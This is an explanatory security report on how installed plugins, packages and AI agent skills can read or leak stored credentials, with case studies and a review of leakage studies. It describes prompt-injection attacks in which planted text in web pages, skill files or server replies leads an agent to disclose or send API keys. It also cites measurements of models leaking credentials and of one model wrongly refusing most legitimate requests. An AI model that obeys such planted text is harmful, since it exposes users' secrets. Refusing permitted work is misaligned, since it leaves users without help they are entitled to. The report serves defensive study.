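# Stored credentials that installed plugins and skills can read, and code that changes after installation

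## How installed code can read stored credentials, and how it can change after it is trusted

Plugins, browser extensions, packages and agent skills are software that people add to a program they already use. People usually get them from a registry, a public catalogue that almost anyone can contribute to, and rarely know the author. An agent skill, the newest of these, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads and follows. Most installed code runs on the user's computer under the user's account, so it can often read the passwords and keys saved there, even ones unrelated to its job. It can also change after someone reviews it, so a plugin that was harmless at first may start copying those secrets to a stranger weeks later.

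Suppose a developer installs a skill so that her AI agent can look up the weather. The weather service requires an API key, which she saves on her laptop. The laptop also holds credentials for her company's cloud account and for the service that hosts her code. The security company ThreatDown describes a real weather-themed skill package that was advertised as a way to profit from betting on temperature forecasts but delivered a password stealer.

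### Credentials and where a laptop keeps them

A credential is any secret that proves a right of access. People mostly use passwords, while programs use API keys, access tokens and private keys. The developer's API key is a string of characters that her software attaches to every request, and the weather service uses it to identify which account to serve and bill. Many services check little beyond whether the string is valid, so they cannot tell the developer from someone who has copied her key. Engineers call such a key a bearer credential because anyone who has it can use it. An account holder can sometimes limit a key to certain operations, or to requests from certain network addresses, which makes it less useful to a thief.

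When a developer logs in to a server with a private key, such as an SSH key, their machine uses the key to sign a challenge and never sends the key over the network. This prevents an eavesdropper from capturing the key, but a program on the same machine can still copy the key file and, unless a passphrase protects it, sign with the copy.

Laptops store these secrets in several places. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and, by default, passes to every program it starts. If the developer puts her weather key in one and launches her agent, each script the agent runs normally receives that key and any others in the same environment. Configuration files are often plain text in the user's home folder, and command-line tools for cloud and code-hosting services commonly keep their tokens in them. File permissions keep out other users of the machine but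 do not distinguish between programs run by the same user. Operating-system stores, such as the Keychain on a Mac, encrypt secrets on the disk and release them once the user has logged in; some also check which program is requesting them. A browser profile holds saved passwords and session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in. A stolen cookie can let a thief into an account without the password.

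ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs continuously on its user's computer. The skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading or social media and used their documentation to persuade users to install a "companion" program. That program downloaded malware that searched for API keys, the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets, Keychain data, browser passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials.

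### Why a weather skill can open a cloud credential

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word *principal* for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and *domain* for the set of objects that a principal can directly access at a given moment. On an ordinary laptop, the principal is the person who has logged in. A program she starts runs as her and can access her whole domain, whatever the program is for. Security writers later named this arrangement *ambient authority*. The weather skill's script only has to name the file with the cloud credentials to open it, because the operating system treats the request as coming from the file's owner.

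Saltzer and Schroeder also described an alternative, the *capability*, which is an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access one particular object. A script that held only a ticket for the weather key could not read the cloud file, even if it knew the file's name. Phone operating systems go partway toward this by giving each app its own storage. Desktop systems were mostly built on the older assumption that all of a user's programs act in the user's interest.

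The same paper contains the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. The weather skill's job requires very little:

- the weather key
- the name of a place
- a connection to the weather service

Under ambient authority, the skill can read the weather key, every other key in the agent's environment, the cloud and code-hosting tokens in the home folder, the SSH keys, the developer's project files and much of her browser profile. The access beyond the weather key matters more than the key itself. Someone who steals the weather key can run up a small bill or exhaust a quota. Depending on their permissions, the cloud credentials may give a thief access to company data, and the code-hosting token may let the thief publish software in the developer's name.

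For a long time this was mainly a problem for system designers, who had to think about *confinement*. Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in a 1973 note, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a "borrowed program" access data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. A downloaded skill is a borrowed program in this sense. Confining it is difficult because the weather skill cannot work without sending something out.

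"Access" to a secret can mean four different acts. A program *reads* a secret when it copies the value into its own memory. It *uses* the secret when it makes a request that depends on it. It *stores* the secret when it writes a copy somewhere new, such as a log, and it *sends* the secret when it transmits it to another party. Sending a secret to a party that has no right to it is exfiltration. The harmless weather skill reads, uses and sends its key, because using an API key normally means sending it to the service that issued it. A rule against sending keys anywhere would therefore break the skill, so a workable rule has to restrict where keys can be sent.

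Defences differ in which of these acts they prevent. A network filter that permits only the weather service would make it much harder for the skill to send the cloud credentials elsewhere, although the skill could still read them. A credential broker, a separate program that makes requests on other code's behalf, lets that code use a credential without reading it. Neither measure necessarily prevents code from misusing a credential where it is stored. If the developer's code-hosting tool is already logged in, a malicious script can run that tool and publish a change without reading the token. Storing is the easiest act to overlook. If a skill writes its full requests, including the key, to a debugging log, it has sent nothing to anyone, but whoever later receives the log, for example in a bug report, also receives the key.

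### Who runs the code, and with what rights

What installed code can reach on a laptop depends on where it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three mechanisms for extending AI models and finds the oldest, ChatGPT plugins, the safest. These plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, ran entirely on their providers' servers rather than on the user's machine. Each plugin could perform only the operations in a published list, and OpenAI reviewed plugins before they entered its store. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

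MCP servers, which followed in November 2024, offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A remote MCP server runs on its operator's machine and receives only what the agent sends to it. A local one runs as an ordinary program on the user's laptop and may have all of the user's access. Users typically install these servers straight from the author's code repository, and the protocol requires no review.

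Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, can run with different levels of access. As Li and colleagues note, a skill runs inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, when a developer uses it through the Claude API. Under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same skill runs with the full rights of the local user, although Claude Code now offers modes that isolate files and network access. A skill's safety therefore depends on the program that loads it. Even a user who turns on a sandbox has trouble judging whether it is tight enough, because the skill format does not require authors to state what a skill needs. A skill can also do harm without a script, because a sentence in its instruction file can direct the agent to open a file using the rights the agent already has.

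Plugins for code editors and agents often run in the same process as the host program and share its memory and rights. Packages, which programmers download to use in their own software, get the rights of whatever program loads them. Many package managers can also run a package's own script during installation, before the programmer has used the package. Browser extensions are more restricted. The browser grants them the permissions they declare and normally blocks them from reading files on the disk. But an extension with permission to read every website can still see what a user types into a login form, so these restrictions protect a developer's SSH keys better than they protect her passwords.

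Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two related, hardened platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They liken skills to applications a user installs and in-process plugins to extensions of the system, and note that both receive the agent's full privileges the moment they load. The agent also uses one shared set of credentials for its outbound calls, whichever skill or document prompted them. The researchers ran 406 attack tasks on replicas of the real platforms. They planted marked credentials in the workspace and watched for them in nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outbound messages, memory files and logs, so the test could detect credentials being stored as well as sent.

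Malicious plugins succeeded in every attempt on the unhardened platforms, whichever language model was used. A more careful model makes no difference there, because the plugin's code runs without the model's approval. Hardening helped in some cases. With GPT-5.4, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 70% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw. Part of that drop came from removing features, including the loader for plugins bundled with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every platform, so hardening made little difference. Least privilege makes platforms less convenient to use, which partly explains why they have been slow to adopt it.

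Most of these systems rely on the user's approval instead of narrow rights. Such approval is a *prescript* in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a rule that someone must follow before getting access so that human judgment can intervene. Approval of a skill is a weak prescript because the user gives it once and it stays in force. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill that the user had approved once. After that approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt.

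### Four ways trusted code can change

A user's approval applies to the code as it existed when they gave it. Programmers have long known of "time of check to time of use" bugs, in which a system checks a file and then, a fraction of a second later, opens a different one that an attacker has put in its place. For installed code, this check-to-use gap can last months. A registry scans the weather skill in March, the developer installs it in May, and the agent runs it whenever she next asks about rain.

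During that time, the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, can upload a new version under the same name, and the registry page keeps its description and download count. The developer who installed the skill in May still has the May files, but a colleague who installs it in August on her recommendation gets a version the developer has never seen.

An update can also replace the copy already on the laptop. If the host program updates automatically, the new version may be installed without the user choosing it. To release a malicious update through the official channel, an attacker normally needs the developer's publishing credential, the secret that lets a developer release new versions. That credential is often a token stored on the developer's laptop, so an attacker whose installed code steals it can reach everyone who uses her software.

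In other cases the installed files stay the same but the content they fetch changes. Li and colleagues point out that a skill's instruction file may direct the agent to run a bundled script, which then downloads and runs more code from the network. With skills, the fetched content can also be ordinary text. If the instructions send the agent to a web page for the current setup steps, whoever controls that page can change what the agent does next. Pinning fixes an installation to one reviewed version by a fingerprint of its contents, but it does not catch these changes because the fingerprint covers only the files in the package.

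The code that changes may be on a remote server rather than on the laptop. Suppose the weather skill sends its requests through an MCP server that a third party runs. The third party can change that server's code at any time, for example to start keeping the keys that users send to it. The server cannot open files on the laptop directly, but it can return text, and an agent that treats the text as instructions may open those files.

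| What changes | Who is affected | Are the installed files different? | What the change can expose in the weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry listing | People who install afterwards | No, for existing users | Nothing on the developer's laptop; on a new user's, everything that user's account can read |
| The installed copy, through an update | Everyone who receives the update | Yes | The weather key, the cloud and code-hosting credentials, and anything else the account can read |
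| Content that the installed copy fetches | Everyone whose copy fetches it after the change | No | The same as for an update, if the agent runs the new code or follows the new instructions |
| A remote server's behaviour | Everyone whose agent connects to it | No | The weather key and the places she asks about; more if the agent obeys text in the replies |

The exposures in the table apply when the skill runs with the developer's full rights. If the skill ran in a sandbox that contained only the weather key and allowed connections only to the weather service, the same four changes could expose little beyond that key. This use of least privilege would keep the cloud credentials out of a malicious update's reach even if every check on the update failed.

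### Code that is malicious from the first day

Plenty of harmful code is already harmful when someone installs it, rather than changing later. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, by Zahn, describes a campaign that the security firm AIR reported on 26 November 2026 and named TrojanPony. Since July an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code and other coding agents on GitHub. The copies did everything the originals did, so a user who tried one would have noticed nothing wrong. They also contained a renamed but genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a malicious library beside it. Installing or using the skill started the updater, which loaded the library, which installed a Trojan on the Windows machine. The Trojan then downloaded further modules, one of which stole credentials.

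AIR counted 487 affected repositories, 413 of them forks (copies of a repository under other accounts). Someone could pick up the malware from these repositories, but the count does not measure how many people did.

The check-to-use gap did not help these skills get past review. On 29 November, one of the fakes was still listed on the skill directory skills.sh with passes from three security scanners, even though it contained the malicious files. Pinning would not have protected users, since it would have preserved the malicious version. It would have been simpler and more effective to install from the original author's repository, or to look inside the folder, where an executable file in a package of written instructions should raise suspicion. The passes were weak evidence of safety. Zahn notes that in June the security firm Trail of Bits used standard tricks to get past the scanners built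 into the directory at the time, usually in less than an hour.

Other campaigns have worked the same way on a larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as AI skills or MCP servers in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Public registries and catalogues listed those fakes more than 600 times. The repositories were copies of other people's projects, with convincing documentation and malware that targeted credentials and active login sessions.

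TrojanPony involved both code that was malicious from the start and trusted code that became malicious. The module that stole credentials was not in the package and was downloaded later. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) adds that the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to put the malware into 20 repositories belonging to a real developer, one of them with 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated job that sent the repositories' stored secrets to a chat channel. People who already relied on those projects were exposed to the changed code even though they had chosen the right author and repository.

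AIR advises anyone who ran one of the fakes to wipe the machine and then replace every credential it held, using a different, clean device. For the developer, that would mean replacing the cloud and code-hosting credentials on her laptop as well as the weather key, even if the skill she had installed only needed the weather key.

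## A study of 17,022 agent skills: how often they expose credentials

TrojanPony's author set out to steal credentials, but many more skills expose them through carelessness. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Credential Leakage in LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills and found credential problems in 520, about 3.1%. They attributed 437 of those to negligence and 83 to malice. Wake Forest University's *AI agents are all the rage—but research shows they leak private data* gives the conference version's title as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*.

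The researchers count as leakage any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated job. This includes a key written to a log on the user's own laptop, even if nobody ever reads the log, so the 3.1% is not the share of skills that gave a key to an attacker.

### From 170,226 skills to 520

The skills came from SkillsMP, a registry that lists skills from public GitHub repositories. On 12 February 2026 the researchers took a snapshot of all 170,226 current and past skills there. They drew a random 10% sample because they planned to run suspicious skills one by one and could not do that for the whole registry.

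The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the word "token" or the prefixes that providers put on their keys. They set aside the 8,343 skills, about half the sample, that contained none.

A second filter checked how the remaining skills handled credentials. In the instructions, it examined the three sentences around each match and kept the skill if a credential word appeared near a verb such as "send" or "store". It also kept passages that were meant to trick someone into revealing a secret, or that resembled prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent will treat it as a command. In the code, it kept matches that were passed directly to a function that sends data, writes a file or prints a log message. That left 3,156 candidates.

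The researchers then ran each candidate skill in its own sandbox under Claude Code. They planted fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and any login settings the skill asked for. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill, so they could recognise it in network traffic, unexpected files or printed output. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary request that matched its advertised purpose. In three further adversarial runs, the content it processed contained a planted instruction, such as text on a web page telling the agent to output the API key. The researchers kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of leakage in at least two ordinary runs or at least one adversarial run.

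Three authors reviewed all 1,427 by hand, comparing each skill's stated purpose with its behavior. In a sandbox, even a skill that sends a weather key to the weather service appears to leak its marked credential, so they classed a skill as harmless if its documentation declared the transmission and its job required it.

| Behaviour in the sandbox | Skills | Negligent | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
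| Leaked under attack, and in at most one ordinary run | 237 | 237 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked under attack and in at least two ordinary runs | 91 | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| Leaked only in ordinary runs | 1,099 | 181 | 11 | 907 |
| Total | 1,427 | 437 | 83 | 907 |

More than half of the negligent skills are in the first row, where a single successful attack was enough for a skill to be counted. That count would probably have been different with another model in Chen's sandbox, because the skill put a key within Claude's reach and Claude then disclosed it. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of agents against phishing, models leaked sensitive information in between 19.9% and 76.7% of cases when the task called for logging in. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2% of those cases and in only 1.8% when nobody had explicitly asked it to log in, but in the second setting it also wrongly refused 88.3% of legitimate requests.

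The table also shows that only 54% of the 520 affected skills leaked credentials in two or more ordinary runs, which casts doubt on the paper's headline figure that 466 of them (89.6%) leak "during normal execution". The 89.6% figure makes more sense as the share that leaked in at least one sandbox run, including attacks.

### Why a logged key reaches the model

Most affected skills had more than one problem. Chen and colleagues counted 1,708 separate issues, including 1,371 in the negligent skills. They classify 1,007 of those 1,371 (73.5%) as information exposure. This category includes keys that appear in a service's replies, but the usual cause is a line of code that a developer added to print a value to the screen while testing and forgot to remove.

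Printing a key does little harm in an ordinary program, because the person looking at the screen usually owns the key. With an agent, the printed output goes to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude runs a skill's script and receives only its output, while the script's code never enters the context window, the text that the model works from. A script can therefore read a key from a file and attach it to a request without exposing it to the model. If the script also prints the key, the host program copies it into the context. One skill in the study, for Google Workspace, printed both tokens it received at login, including the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

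If the weather skill's author left in a line that prints each request in full, the script prints the developer's key when she asks about rain, and the key becomes part of the conversation. The host program sends that conversation to the company that runs the model and may save it in a session log, so the key could now be stolen from more places. The model may also repeat the key in an answer, or an instruction planted in a web page may get the model to send it elsewhere.

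Sharing a session log can also expose keys. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) describes a skill, prompt-log, that exports an agent's session history as a readable, shareable document without removing any keys that an earlier script printed.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks should remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before it reaches the model. This should work well for API keys with a standard prefix and less well for an ordinary password, which looks like any other word.

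### Hardcoded keys and the copies that survive

Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were hardcoded credentials, which are secrets that a developer wrote into the skill's files and then published. These mostly endanger the developer, whose key anyone can copy, rather than the person who installs the skill. One web-scraping skill included its developer's session cookie, so every request it made used the developer's login.

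The commit messages (notes that developers attach to each change) showed signs of AI assistance in 77 of the 107 skills, or 72%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI coding tools may be spreading insecure habits. But they give no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded keys, and if developers write most skills with AI help, 72% would not be unusual.

The paper's figures for repairs appear inconsistent. It reports that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after the researchers contacted the registry, which would be 98 of the 107 skills. Elsewhere it refers to 107 repositories that removed their credentials, which would be all of them. Both could be true if the percentage counts individual credentials (228 of 249) and every repository removed at least one. But the paper also gives a figure for AI assistance, 71.96% of "cases", which matches 77 out of 107 and no whole number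 out of 249, so "cases" seems to mean skills. Most likely, 107 skills had hardcoded credentials to begin with and 98 were free of them by the end.

Deleting a key from a file does not stop the key from working, and the file may have copies. Chen and colleagues found credentials from the repaired repositories in more than 50 forks, which do not pick up deletions from the original. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that even after an owner rewrites a repository's history, old data may remain in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests. Truffle Security showed that outsiders could still reach data from some deleted and private repositories, and GitHub replied that it had designed the system that way. According to The Stack's *'Rotate your keys now'*, Truffle's researchers found 40 API keys belonging to an AI company in a deleted fork.

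A key that survives in a fork is harmless once the service that issued it has revoked it. Chen and colleagues call the credentials in the forks "live", but they don't describe testing whether the services still accepted them or report how many owners revoked their keys. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) did check the credentials they found in 238,180 skills, and only 12 worked. Chen's rate of hardcoded credentials is more than a hundred times higher than that rate of working ones. Some of the gap must come from keys that no longer worked, and some from passwords and cookies that are harder for an outsider to verify.

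Malicious code survives in copies too. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, but only from its listing. After someone reported one of them, a fake trading skill called bybit-trading, maintainers banned its publisher, but a search by name still found four forks. Searching by name is a poor way to find copies, since one malicious payload in the study had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 different skill names.

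### How many skills are malicious

The 83 malicious skills make up 0.49% of the sample. If the sample is representative, SkillsMP had about 830 malicious skills on the day of the snapshot. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 660 to 1,000. The paper's margin of error of one percentage point is appropriate for a share near 50%, but it is about twice the 0.49% found here.

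One of the 83, weather-data-fetcher, offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker, which is the risk the developer in the weather example faces. Fifty-five of the malicious skills opened a back door or ran code from elsewhere, while 16 went after credentials directly. Given ambient authority, a back door can expose the same credentials later. Another skill, badguy1, contained five kinds of attack. Its name suggests it may have been a demonstration, but it still counts as malicious.

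An overlapping team had found a much lower rate in the same registry a few weeks earlier. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 136 malicious skills among the 73,193 they collected from SkillsMP in January 2026, or 0.19%. The registry had more than doubled by mid-February, and the newer skills may have been malicious more often. The two studies also filtered differently. Across the two registries it covered, the January study sent 4.4% of skills to the sandbox, compared with 18.5% in Chen's, so it had fewer chances to find malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

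### What the filters miss and what the reviewers had to judge

Chen's count of malicious skills may also be too low. A skill that downloads and runs another program, as TrojanPony's did, may not mention credentials, so the keyword search could drop it at the first step. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and looked at one function at a time. It could miss a script that copied a key into a variable whose name didn't suggest a credential and then sent that variable. Each skill had only two minutes to run in the sandbox, and the fake keys would not have worked at real services, so code that runs only after a successful login may never have run.

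Liu and colleagues re-examined a sample of candidates that had shown no malicious behaviour in their sandbox. They found that 93% contained dormant triggers, code that waits for some condition and had not run within the time limit. Chen and colleagues describe no similar check of the skills they discarded.

The three reviewers separated negligence from malice by judging each developer's intent. They agreed closely (an average kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were all comparing the same documentation with the same behaviour. Other experts have disagreed about the skill buy-anything, which asks for a user's full card number and security code, puts them into a command, and offers to remember them for next time. Snyk lists it among functional skills that are "not active malware", although the same article later calls such skills malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556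 OpenClaw skills, includes it among 49 that are likely malicious. The skill's instructions openly describe collecting the card details, so a reviewer has to decide whether its author was careless or dishonest.

### Why Snyk's rate is higher

In February 2026 the security company Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills on ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw, and reported that 283 (7.1%) mishandled credentials. This is more than double Chen's rate, but the two studies counted different things. Snyk's scanner used fixed rules and language models to look for risky instructions, such as printing a key or saving it in a plain-text memory file. One skill, moltyverse-email, includes an instruction to share an inbox link that contains the API key.

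Snyk could count a skill without seeing it leak a key, and Chen's reviewers might have judged some of the same skills harmless because the skills declared what they did with the key. But Chen's 3.1% includes malicious skills and skills with hardcoded keys, which Snyk counts separately. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), lists 76 malicious skills and 34 with hardcoded secrets.

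Registries also differ in how many of their skills contain a script. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 44% of ClawHub's skills do, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. A collection drawn from several registries, such as the roughly 150,000 skills from seven registries in *MalSkills* (2026), will give a different rate.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
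| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 from SkillsMP | Skills that expose credentials, by accident or design | 520 | 3.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | Malicious skills | 83 | 0.49% |
| Liu and colleagues | 73,193 from SkillsMP | Malicious skills | 136 | 0.19% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Malicious skills | 400 | 0.27% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub | Malicious skills | 76 | 1.9% |
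| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | Likely malicious skills | 49 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub | Skills with instructions that mishandle credentials | 283 | 7.1% |

Raw scanner results vary even more. Holzbauer and colleagues report that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the registry.

### What one snapshot cannot show

Chen's figures describe SkillsMP on one day in February. By autumn, the registry listed more than 1.6 million skills, according to Wake Forest University. The estimate of 830 malicious skills is weak evidence about a collection nine times as large.

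Skills also change over time. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had revised at least 40% of 7,959 skill files after creating them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 84,200 skills that had each changed several times, and found that changes made for security reasons usually did not lower the risk that scanners reported. Most revisions are ordinary maintenance, but a study that checks each skill only once would miss clean skills that later started printing a key or sending it elsewhere.

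Fixes may never reach developers who have already copied a skill. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of skills that developers had copied into their own projects, found that 53% of the copies received no updates afterward. If the weather skill's author removes the line that prints the key, a copy that isn't updated will still print the developer's key.

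## The JetBrains plugins that stole API keys: what permission systems can and cannot prevent

In a campaign that came to light in June 2026, users typed their API keys into malicious plugins themselves. By contrast, careless skills leak keys by accident, and TrojanPony's victims did not know that a password stealer was searching their machines. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found at least 15 of the malicious plugins on JetBrains Marketplace, the registry for JetBrains' code editors. Seven publisher accounts had released them, the earliest at the end of October 2025.

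### How the plugins got the keys

The plugins worked as advertised, using language models from DeepSeek and other companies for chat, code review, bug finding, unit tests and automatic commit messages. To use one, a developer opened its settings, pasted in an API key for a provider such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or SiliconFlow, and clicked Apply. The plugin saved the key and, with no on-screen notice, immediately sent an unencrypted copy to a server unrelated to any of those providers.

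Users deliberately gave the plugins their keys. A plugin that calls a paid model on a user's account needs a key for that account, and many legitimate plugins collect keys in the same way. But users had not agreed to let the plugins send those keys to a second destination.

The code that Makari published sends a key only if it has a common prefix and is exactly 51 characters long, so that version would not have sent keys in other formats. JetBrains still told users to treat every key they had entered as stolen, which was the safer advice because other versions may have sent those keys too.

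The plugins also had a paid tier. After a user paid a small fee, the attacker's server sent the plugin a working API key to use in place of the user's own. Makari suspects that the attacker was reselling keys stolen from other users, but presents this only as a theory.

The number of victims is unknown. Makari's download figures for the 15 plugins add up to 69,990, but two plugins, CodeGPT AI Assistant and DeepSeek AI Assist, account for 53,298 of those downloads. Makari dates their release to 9 and 10 June, about a week before the campaign became public. The other 13 had 16,692 downloads, most of them over several months. The two large figures may be inflated, since publishers can easily raise download counts and the listings carried fake five-star reviews. Some people who downloaded a plugin will never have entered a key.

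### What JetBrains did

JetBrains (2026) received the reports on 16 June. It removed the plugins, closed the seven accounts and marked the plugins as broken in its own systems, which makes each user's editor disable them the next time it starts. This went further than SkillsMP's removal of malicious skills, which left installed copies alone. But an editor left open for days keeps running the plugin until it restarts. Disabling a plugin also does not protect a key it has already sent, so JetBrains told users to revoke their keys and check their accounts for unexplained spending.

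The plugins had passed JetBrains' checks before publication. Makari mentions a manual review. JetBrains says its automated Plugin Verifier looked for compatibility problems and did not trace data or detect malware. It also says that each function the plugins called seemed normal on its own. The attackers had not disguised the code that sent the keys, according to heise (2026), a German technology news site, so someone who read those lines could easily have spotted the theft.

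JetBrains is now adding rules that flag unencrypted connections, hard-coded IP addresses and plugins that switch off certificate checks for the whole editor. The 15 plugins did all three. An attacker can easily avoid the first two rules by using encryption and registering a domain name. The plugins didn't need to switch off certificate checks to steal keys, because an unencrypted connection has no certificate to check. Another new rule triggers a code review when a plugin handles settings that look like API keys. This rule is harder to avoid, because a plugin has to accept a key to steal it this way. But many legitimate plugins will trigger it too, and reviewers must find the few relevant lines in each.

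JetBrains also warns that its verified badge confirms a publisher's identity but does not guarantee that the code is safe. It recommends AI tools that use the Agent Client Protocol, a standard it developed with the editor company Zed for exchanging structured messages between an agent and an editor. This should reduce what a tool can do inside the editor, but a tool that calls a model with the user's key still needs access to that key.

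### Why permission to read the key would not have helped

JetBrains plugins run without a sandbox. If the editor had asked users for permission, as a phone does, a legitimate AI assistant plugin would have requested permission to read the key that the user enters and to connect to the internet. The malicious plugins would have requested the same permissions. Even a user who fully understood the prompt would have approved both, because the plugin could not have worked without them.

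A permission that named allowed destinations would have worked better. If the editor had let the plugins connect only to OpenAI, DeepSeek and SiliconFlow, they could not have sent the copied keys to the attacker's server. But it is hard to decide who should write the list. If the plugin's author writes it, the author can include the attacker's server, and here had a plausible excuse, since the plugins contacted that server to check whether a user had paid. If the user writes it, the user has to know which addresses each provider uses. JetBrains could maintain a list for the large providers, but would need exceptions for companies that run their own models.

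A list of permitted destinations also fails when an attacker can receive data through a service on it. *Protect Your Secrets* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li, 2024) mentions a fake code formatter for the editor VS Code that looked for secrets and sent them to the attacker through the chat service Discord. A company whose developers use Discord might well have permitted its address.

A credential broker would avoid the problem because the plugin would never read the key. Without one, users can follow JetBrains' advice to restrict each key to particular models and set a strict spending cap.

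### Four questions about a permission system

Makari describes these 15 plugins taking only the keys that users entered. Permissions are more useful for protecting the other credentials that a plugin can access but has no reason to. How well a host program protects those depends on what it lets plugins read, where it lets them send data, whether updates need permission again, and whether it can distinguish one plugin from another.

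| Kind of code | What may it read? | Where may it send data? | Does an update ask again? | Can the host tell one plugin from another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains plugins | Whatever the editor can | Anywhere | No; there are no permissions to extend | Well enough to disable one, but all run inside the editor |
| VS Code extensions | Whatever the editor can | Anywhere | No | In its secret storage, but not when they open files or connect to the network |
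| Browser extensions | Pages on permitted sites, and their own storage | Almost anywhere | Only if it needs permissions that carry a new warning | Yes |
| Agent skills in Claude Code, without a sandbox | Whatever the agent can, sometimes after a prompt | Anywhere, sometimes after a prompt | No | Barely; they all act through the same agent |
| Code in a sandbox with lists | Listed files | Listed addresses | No, but the old limits still apply | Only if each has its own sandbox |

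### VS Code and its secret storage

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gives extensions about as much freedom as JetBrains does. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, they can do anything the editor can. Since version 1.97, users have had to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. This trust applies to the publisher rather than to a particular version, so updates don't trigger another prompt. The same confirmation also covers the publishers of any other extensions that the new one depends on.

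Microsoft relies on its own checks instead. Its marketplace scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines, and tests extensions in a virtual machine. If Microsoft later blocks an extension, the editor uninstalls it automatically. These checks can miss attacks. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li uploaded demonstration attacks that passed the marketplace's vetting, then withdrew them.

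VS Code does offer extensions separate storage for credentials. Its SecretStorage function stores each secret under the extension that saved it and gives other extensions no direct way to request it. But extensions don't have to use it, and any extension can read another's ordinary settings. If the developer in the weather example enters an OpenAI key into an assistant that keeps it in those settings, a malicious weather extension can request the key from the editor by name, without searching the disk.

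To find out how common this is, Liu and colleagues collected the marketplace's extensions in September 2023 and kept the 27,261 that had source code and at least ten installs. Their program traced where each extension put the data it handled, and a language model they trained on hand-labelled examples classified the data as a credential or not. Of these extensions, 2,325 (8.5%) exposed credentials to other extensions. Among 179 AI coding assistants, 97 (54%) did. One of them, ChatGPT - EasyCode, had 331,000 installs and stored its users' OpenAI keys in its settings.

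The 8.5% mixes different problems. It includes 620 extensions that ask for a credential in an input box, because users usually paste keys and any extension can read the clipboard. These count even if they then store the key safely in SecretStorage. A better measure of careless storage is the 1,599 extensions (5.9%) that kept credentials in their settings or in a database file that all extensions share. The study looked for credentials that could be stolen and did not measure thefts, and its data is now three years old. Of the developers the researchers emailed, 438 opened the message and only 15 promised a fix.

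### Operating-system stores and trusted programs

SecretStorage depends on the operating system's credential store. According to *VS Code Extension Development*, a developer's blog post (ice-ice-bear, 2026), VS Code uses Keychain on a Mac, Credential Manager on Windows, and a keyring such as GNOME's on Linux. These stores differ in how they treat a request from another program.

The Mac's Keychain can attach to each secret a list of programs that may read it without the user's approval. It identifies programs by their digital signatures, so malware cannot read the secret just by naming itself VS Code. If the weather skill's script requested a secret whose list includes only VS Code, macOS would prompt the developer for approval first. Windows' Credential Manager generally lets any program running under a user account read the secrets that other programs saved there, and Linux keyrings usually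 do the same once the user has unlocked them.

An extension passes the Mac's check because its code runs inside the editor. Keychain receives a request from a program with Microsoft's valid signature and approves it. Only VS Code can identify which extension made the request. ice-ice-bear also describes a way to start the editor's own program with a different script, which may then access the editor's secrets.

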